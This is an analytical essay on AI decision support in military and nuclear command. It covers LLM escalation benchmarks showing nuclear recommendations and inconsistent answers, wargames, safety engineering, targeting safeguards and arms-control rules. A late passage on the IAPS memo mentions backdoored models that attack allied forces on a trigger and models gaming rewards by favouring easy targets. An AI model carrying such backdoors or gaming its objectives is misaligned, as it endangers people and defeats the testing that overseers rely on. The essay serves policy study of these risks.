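Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend either no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

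The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of these answers. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, and the combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM. Averaged across the models, the combined rate was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and some differences may make strategic sense.

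The more worrying result for a headquarters is how often the answers changed. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once gets a single confident recommendation and cannot see that the next run might contradict it. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, but a model that answers consistently may still recommend nuclear use. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers.

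The benchmark has no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and its fixed options leave out much of what diplomats do. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, usually proposing combinations or conditions instead, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

### From player to adviser

GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's tournament and the benchmark, and the results look very different. It used tactical nuclear weapons in nine of 14 appearances in the tournament, but recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its benchmark answers. Part of the gap is arithmetic. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of such games:

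1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

This calculation assumes that the turns are independent, which they are not. Still, 28 percent is far below 64 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of the games, since Payne's players could lose, sometimes had a deadline and faced an opponent that kept escalating. Neither figure is the probability that the model would start a nuclear war.

In a real headquarters the model would only advise, and a president or general could reject its recommendations. The rate at which a model launches nuclear weapons in a game is therefore a poor guide to how often a country would. But the model's tendencies can still influence people's decisions. If it never suggests a concession, the officer who reads its three options may not consider one. If it overstates the enemy's aggression, every option it drafts will respond to that exaggerated threat. The Israeli soldiers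 who preferred human intelligence to AI intelligence might resist such advice, but an officer who doesn't know that a model shaped the assessment has no particular reason to.

Games can reveal these tendencies, but they cannot show that a system is safe to use. One reason, which Matlin (2026) gives in *Position*, is that a language model may also referee an open-ended game, so the same kind of system decides both what a country tries to do and whether it succeeds. If the referee describes every naval patrol as a provocation, the game will escalate whatever the players intend. Matlin argues that no such game should inform military planning without an auditable case for its safety, and that for now games are best used to look for failures. A headquarters would learn more by testing its actual system with its own staff, documents and instructions, and comparing the resulting decisions with those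 of a staff working without it.

### Could automation also buy time?

People who favour automation reply that it can also slow a crisis down. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* points out that a president with only minutes to decide can hardly ask for a new option, such as one that spares certain targets. A decision-support tool might draw up that option and estimate the civilian deaths in time. Shanahan, who is otherwise wary, accepts that AI could improve early warning and help countries check each other's compliance with arms control agreements. In the time budget above, software that cut the assessment from six minutes to two would give the president of a country under submarine attack five minutes to decide instead of one.

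The benefit of a faster assessment depends on how leaders use the time it saves. They could telephone the other side, or their staffs could use up the time by planning for a faster launch. American commanders had a similar choice in the war with Iran. The faster assessment must also be at least as accurate as the old one. Direct comparison with satellite data exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. If the new process removes that comparison, the president might have four more minutes to decide but be relying on a false warning.

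Another reply is that no government has to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep that decision. Keeping it with people deals with the most extreme danger, but it would not have stopped the report about the Chinese ship, because people made every decision in that case.

The record of past crises is also more reassuring than the simulations. The USS Vincennes killed 290 people in 1988, but no wider war between the United States and Iran followed. Russian officers tracked the Norwegian rocket in 1995 until they saw that it was heading away. Even in October 1962, when American and Soviet forces were on high alert, leaders backed down and made concessions, which Payne's models never did. Mistakes and provocations have often not led to war because governments wanted to avoid one and looked for ways to do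 so.

Those governments usually had time to assess events before responding. President John F. Kennedy's advisers recorded 43 hours of meetings during the Cuban missile crisis, according to Payne. After the Vincennes fired, Iran's leaders could wait days before deciding how to respond, and no Iranian missile battery had orders to return fire automatically. If both navies had let software return fire within a minute, their leaders could not have acted on their wish to avoid a war until after the first exchange.

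## What would let people detect and stop a failure in time?

To avoid starting a war by mistake, leaders need time to find the mistake and a way to halt what their forces have started. It is hard to establish which safeguards make both possible, because investigators write much more about safeguards that were missing in an accident than about those that prevented one.

### Simple barriers

The designers of nuclear weapons could not rely on anyone noticing a problem, because the bomb might be inside a burning aircraft. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) credits their success to simple mechanical parts and three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Isolation means a physical barrier keeps electrical energy away from the detonators. Incompatibility means the barrier opens only for a signal so unusual that lightning or a damaged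 cable is very unlikely to produce it. Inoperability means heat or a heavy blow permanently disables an essential part of the bomb before destroying the barrier.

Leveson notes that there was no nuclear explosion when American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and at Thule, Greenland, in 1968. These accidents are weaker evidence for the three principles than they appear, because American designers only began to build all three into bombs in the 1970s.

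Command systems can use the same ideas. NORAD applied a kind of incompatibility when it changed its line-check messages in 1980, and a kind of isolation when it moved its software tests to a separate site. Locking a launcher until its crew has realigned the radar would apply inoperability. Such barriers cost money and can delay a genuine order. They also don't prevent a strike ordered for bad reasons, because a properly authorised order opens the lock even if the target record behind it is wrong.

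For nuclear command, Leveson wants engineers to use hardware instead of software wherever hardware is easier to trust, and to keep AI out altogether because nobody can show that it is reliable enough. AI's greater capability since she wrote doesn't answer that objection, because passing 10,000 tests doesn't show the conditions in which a model will fail. She concedes that nuclear command can't go on avoiding software in critical functions. Banning AI there would also mean losing the better early warning that Shanahan hopes it could provide, and a ban wouldn't have stopped the false report about a Chinese ship, which came from outside nuclear command.

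### Finding the dangerous combination beforehand

Leveson describes a planned test by a Navy pilot whose aircraft was one of several ferrying missiles. He aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, but an antenna was in the way. The software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile in such cases, so it fired a live one. The pilot had followed his instructions and no part had broken, but apparently nobody knew about this feature.

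Hazard analysis of the whole system is meant to find such combinations before the system is used. Leveson's version, STPA, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts start with the event they want to prevent, such as an unintended launch. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with commands going down and reports coming back up. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous. Then they look for ways this could happen and change the design to rule them out.

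The US Missile Defense Agency used the method in 2005, shortly before it deployed and field-tested its system for intercepting ballistic missiles. The real design is secret, so Leveson uses a fictional system to illustrate the kinds of problem the analysts found. One command, "Fire Enable", prepares a launch station to accept orders to fire. The fire-control computer sends it when an operator has declared "Weapons Free" and the computer has at least one active track. The software could mark a track as inactive if the radar lost it for a certain time, if its predicted moment of impact had passed or if an interceptor had destroyed the object. But operators could switch off all three options. Old tracks would then stay active, and a mistaken "Weapons Free" would trigger "Fire Enable" even if there was nothing to intercept.

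The computer also took a moment to warn operators when a launch station changed from simulated interceptors to live ones, and during that short delay a practice command could reach a live launcher. American officers had seen a similar mix of test and real data on their warning screens in November 1979. The analysts also noticed that "Fire Enable" and "Fire Disable" travelled on different channels. If "Fire Enable" was delayed, it could arrive after "Fire Disable", and the launch station would treat a cancelled order as current.

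Testing each part separately would not have revealed the first two problems, because every part was doing what its specification required. The analysis found them on paper, which is better evidence than most safeguards have. But Leveson invented the method, and her paper does not compare its results with those of another team using older techniques on the same system, or count the hazards that STPA missed. The analysis takes experts' time, and redesign is expensive late in a project, which is when the agency did it. A headquarters that replaces its AI models every few months would need to repeat much of the work.

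### Dated records and a second look

A target record that shows the date and source of each statement helps people notice when information is old. The date must be that of the evidence rather than the latest review. Marking the Minab school's record "reviewed 2025" would have made the information look more current than marking it "label from before 2016, imagery from 2019". The support for dating records comes more from accidents like Minab and USS Liberty than from any trial of the practice.

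Software can date entries with little effort, but someone has to go back through the old ones to find out where each claim came from. Some sources are secret, so an officer may see only that a source exists. Minab's planners went ahead despite warnings about old data, so a date helps only when someone has the time and authority to act on it.

Independent confirmation can also expose a record that is recent but wrong. Direct sensor data showed that the missile attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false, and a new photograph could likewise show that a record about a building is wrong. If a drone spent 20 minutes over each of 340 targets a day, the rate of the Iran campaign, the observation would take about 113 hours. That would require roughly five drones over the target area around the clock, not counting flights there and back. A large air force can do this where the enemy can't shoot the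 drones down. Where the enemy can, each second look may mean losing a drone, so commanders will want to reserve second looks for doubtful cases, which they must first be able to identify.

### Limits on where and how fast

*AI for Military Decision-Making*, a brief published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in April 2025, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a decision-support system, and withdraw permission when conditions change (Probasco, Toner et al., 2025). It gives the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston, which would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. It also recommends extra scrutiny for software that predicts what people will do, because there are no known laws of human behaviour comparable to the physics of a missile's flight.

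One precedent for limiting when software can act is the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that protects ships from missiles at short range. It can fire by itself, but crews may switch on that setting only under strict conditions and by a known procedure. The Navy accepts the risk of automatic fire when the alternative may be losing the ship. Such a limit is hardest to follow when the war moves somewhere the developers didn't expect, because a commander will then most want to keep the software running, even though it is least likely to work.

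A cap on the number of strikes limits the damage a fault does before somebody finds it. Suppose snow makes a model mislabel vehicles, so that 2 percent of the strikes it recommends are wrong, and somebody discovers the fault after 12 hours. At 340 strikes a day, the force will have made 170 strikes by then, three or four of them wrong. With a cap of 100 a day, it will have made 50, one of them wrong. The error rate is the same in both cases, so the cap reduces the damage only if somebody finds the fault. The cap also prevents 120 strikes, nearly all of them on correct targets. If reviewers use the slower pace to check each target properly, the error rate would fall as well.

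### Working without the network

Designers must decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact with headquarters. Holding fire is usually safe in a planned strike but not for a ship under missile attack, so a single default for all weapons would be a mistake.

Staff also need a way to keep working without the network, such as the whiteboard maps that some soldiers kept at the Mojave exercise. A headquarters can switch off its network for a few hours during an exercise to find out how much it depends on it and to give staff practice at doing the work by hand. This takes training time, and the headquarters must keep enough staff for the manual work.

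A lost link can be less dangerous if the unit's orders explain their purpose and the conditions in which to stop, because the unit can then act sensibly by itself. For example, a commander could order, "Destroy the rockets in the warehouse before dark. Do not strike if they have gone or civilians are inside." A unit given only the coordinates would not know what to do if the situation changed. The Marine Corps wrote its story about the lieutenant and the impassable valley to teach officers to leave such room for judgement.

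There are historical reasons both to trust local judgement and to be cautious about it. In 1979, a duty officer rightly decided not to raise the alert level after a warning from a radar in Oregon. In 2020, by Iran's account, a launcher operator who had lost contact with his superiors fired on an airliner against orders. Commanders can get much of the benefit of local judgement by letting more people stop an attack than start one, just as any sailor on an aircraft carrier could call off a landing. But a ship's crew launching a cruise missile from hundreds of kilometres away can't see the target, however much discretion they have.

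### Trained people and a record of mistakes

Probasco and colleagues want operators to study a system's limits, practise with it in safe conditions and, if their work affects lethal decisions, pass an examination for an official qualification. Whole units would also need regular certification, since the software and the battlefield keep changing. The West Point experiment gives some support for this, though nobody knows how much of the cadets' advantage came from training. Training also takes experienced people away from their regular work, and it can't give operators evidence that the screen doesn't show.

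The CSET brief proposes that each unit have a "Responsible AI officer", similar to the safety officers many units already have, who would report AI failures to a central database that operators and researchers could search. NORAD had no count of its computer errors before June 1980, so such a database would fill a gap. An officer reporting on her own unit would still have the motive to stay silent that Sagan described, particularly if her commander writes her appraisal. The brief also suggests making some reports public. If governments were used to disclosing such failures, one might more easily persuade another that an alarming movement of forces was caused by a software fault.

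All five of CSET's recommendations concern people and organisations, because its researchers regard people as the last line of defence. Leveson would start with the design, because she thinks that operator error usually results from a design that made it inevitable, and that everyone then blames the operator. A well-funded programme can act on both views. When money is short, it may have to choose, and a course for operators is usually cheaper and quicker to buy than a new design.

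### One strike request

A fictional request shows how differently the safeguards work. At two in the afternoon, software at a headquarters recommends a missile strike on a warehouse beside a river port, which it lists as a store for rockets. Five things are wrong:

- The record is eight years old, and a clinic now occupies half the building.
- A vision model has labelled a mobile crane in the yard as a rocket launcher.
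- A scout reported people queuing outside, but a language model left this out of its summary.
- The missile battery held an exercise that morning, and a practice launch command could still reach a live missile.
- Headquarters will discover the clinic at 2:20 and cancel the strike, but the link to the battery will fail before the message arrives.

| Safeguard | What it would probably catch | What it would probably miss |
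|---|---|---|
| Simple barriers | The practice command, if live missiles ignore practice signals | Everything wrong with the target, because an approved order opens the lock |
| Hazard analysis | The practice command and the lost cancellation, if analysts did the work beforehand | The clinic, though it might reveal that nobody has to recheck old records |
| Dates and sources | The old record, and the queue if an officer opens the scout's original report | The crane, because the picture is new |
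| Independent confirmation | The clinic, the crane and the queue, if a person or a drone takes a new look | The practice command and the lost cancellation |
| Limits on scope and rate | The whole request, if the commander has barred the software from towns | All five errors, if the port lies inside the permitted area |
| Ability to work without links | The lost cancellation, if the battery needs a fresh go-ahead just before launch | Everything wrong with the target |
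| Orders that leave room for judgement | The queue, if the scout can call off the strike by another radio | The clinic, if nobody near the port can reach the battery |
| Operator training | The crane, and perhaps the missing details in the summary | The old record, if the screen shows no date |

A new look at the port catches the most errors in this example, but it doesn't address the practice command, which could cause a launch even if everyone agreed to spare the warehouse. The safeguards also delay the strike. If a drone needs 25 minutes to reach the port and the final go-ahead takes another two, the strike comes 27 minutes later. That delay matters little if the target is a warehouse, but a real launcher that was about to fire from the yard could kill people across the river before the strike.

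### Rules for weapons, and a gap for advice

People under pressure tend to drop safeguards that take time and money unless someone requires them. Existing rules differ in whom they bind and whether they cover software that recommends targets.

| Rule or pledge | Whom it binds | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | All sides in a conflict | Yes, because they govern the attack however someone chose the target |
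| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | The US military, whose leaders can change it | No |
| US statement of policy on AI and nuclear weapons, passed for fiscal year 2025 | The US government, without penalties | Only in part |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Nobody; it is a pledge | Yes |
| US and Chinese statement on nuclear decisions, 2024 | Nobody; it is a pledge | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Nobody; it is a recommendation | Yes, within nuclear command |
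| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Nobody yet | No |

Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows weapons that select and attack targets without a human approving each shot, though people often think it requires that approval. Certain types of these weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but leaders can waive that review when the military need is urgent.

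Rosen and Anderson-Samways focus on a gap in the directive in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They write that the directive covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks plans. They attribute this gap to a mistaken assumption that such software preserves human judgement because a person gives the order.

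They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to this software. A named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target or recommend force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting. The military would keep readable logs of the system's reasoning, and lawyers would review the software, as they already review new weapons.

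The main obstacle to meeting the review requirement at the pace of a modern campaign is staffing, which a large military can decide to pay for. Reviewing 340 targets a day, with ten minutes at each of four stages, would take about 227 hours of work daily. If each reviewer can spend six hours a day on this, it would take 38 people. These figures are assumptions, and a difficult target would take far longer than ten minutes.

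Logs are a less certain remedy because, according to research cited in the CSET brief, language models sometimes invent justifications that fit what the user expects. Logs would still show investigators what the officer saw before approving. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to demand faithful reasoning traces from suppliers, but a supplier would have trouble proving that a trace is faithful.

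The memo also recommends more research, common standards for buying such software, and training for operators, commanders and technical staff. The research would address faults that ordinary testing can miss. For example, someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but attacks allied forces when it meets a certain trigger. A model could also learn to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm, if its developers rewarded confirmed targets. Researchers have seen similar faults in experiments with advanced models, but not in a military operation. Congress has ordered the creation of a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and the memo asks for more testing in the meantime.

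One reasonable objection to putting all decision support under a weapons directive is that senior reviewers would soon have thousands of small applications to review, and not all of them need the same scrutiny. A program that searches diplomatic cables for overflight restrictions, for example, needs less than one that ranks buildings for destruction. The memo's accountability rule avoids most of this problem by applying only to target generation and recommendations of lethal force. It would still be hard to decide which programs the rule covers, because a summary written for another purpose can end up in a target file.

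### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree on human control over the final nuclear decision than on anything else in this field. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement matters because China had said little on the subject before. But it doesn't define its terms, provide for inspections, or address the warnings and assessments that lead up to the decision.

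The US Congress went slightly further in its defence act for fiscal year 2025. The act declares it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. It sets no penalty for breaching that policy. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon had promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president as well as to carrying out his decision. That promise also covers the steps before the president decides, but a new administration can drop it without asking Congress.

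The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, an American initiative that more than 50 governments have endorsed, covers decision support as well as weapons. It asks governments to train users, test systems throughout their service and be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. The first version, from February 2023, included human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that governments endorsed that November did not. Russia and China have not joined.

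In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It called for human control over these systems, which made it broader than the statement by Biden and Xi. The United States and Russia voted against it. The American vote suggests that agreement is much harder to reach when it covers the whole command system, though it didn't reverse the American promise about the final decision. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so a nuclear-armed state that votes against one has no duty to follow it.

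### Two more years in Geneva

The most prominent attempt at a binding treaty concerns autonomous weapons and takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before its review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

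The UN arms conference ended on 21 November with a compromise on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons and raised procedural objections. Supporters of a treaty replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind.

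The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The UN's disarmament chief acknowledged in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that it could be viewed positively or negatively, since the secretary-general had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

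Wide support alone can't overcome the convention's consensus rule. The Stop Killer Robots campaign page *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* lists far more governments supporting a General Assembly resolution than the convention has members. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997. Such a treaty would come sooner and could be stricter, but the countries that build most of these weapons probably wouldn't join.

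Even a strict treaty might not cover most of the systems involved in the Minab strike or the war in Gaza. The UN definition that Jurist cites applies to weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Software that finds a building, ranks it and proposes a missile falls outside that definition if an officer approves the strike with a click. A government could comply fully and still have an officer approve a target every few seconds.

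Checking compliance would be difficult too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this problem with an older one in nuclear arms control. A treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can do the same for drones, because a drone that needs permission to fire and a drone that doesn't may differ by only one software setting, which the owner can change after the inspectors leave.

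Limits on military AI are hard to verify, so a government that obeys a treaty may fear that its rival is secretly breaking it. This gives some support to the American and Russian preference for flexibility. But compliance with the existing laws of war is also hard to verify, and few governments conclude that those laws should be voluntary. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and suggest that governments build confidence through openness in the meantime. For example, two governments could exchange the rules under which their air defences may fire automatically. Neither could confirm that the other had told the truth, but if an incident occurred, each would know what the other had promised.

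### A supplier's conditions

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether a company may set limits that the law does not. Anthropic had two restrictions, on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to kill without human involvement and that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its officials argued that the law and the military's own rules already limit what commanders may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto over operations. A commander who depends on a tool in wartime also needs to know that it will keep working, and can't stop to negotiate with a company over whether its terms allow an unforeseen use. But a developer may know better than its customer how a model fails, as the maker of an aircraft engine does when it sets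 a temperature limit.

When Anthropic refused to give way in early 2026, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic went to court. Its competitors have since agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so one company's refusal has not kept the technology from the military.

The company's two restrictions, on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, would not have prevented most of the failures that decision-support software can cause. They did not cover a model that recommends targets in Maven for an officer to approve. Directive 3000.09 has the same gap. The restrictions also lasted only as long as the contract. If Congress wrote either limit into law, it would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, and a commander would know before a war what the software was allowed to do.
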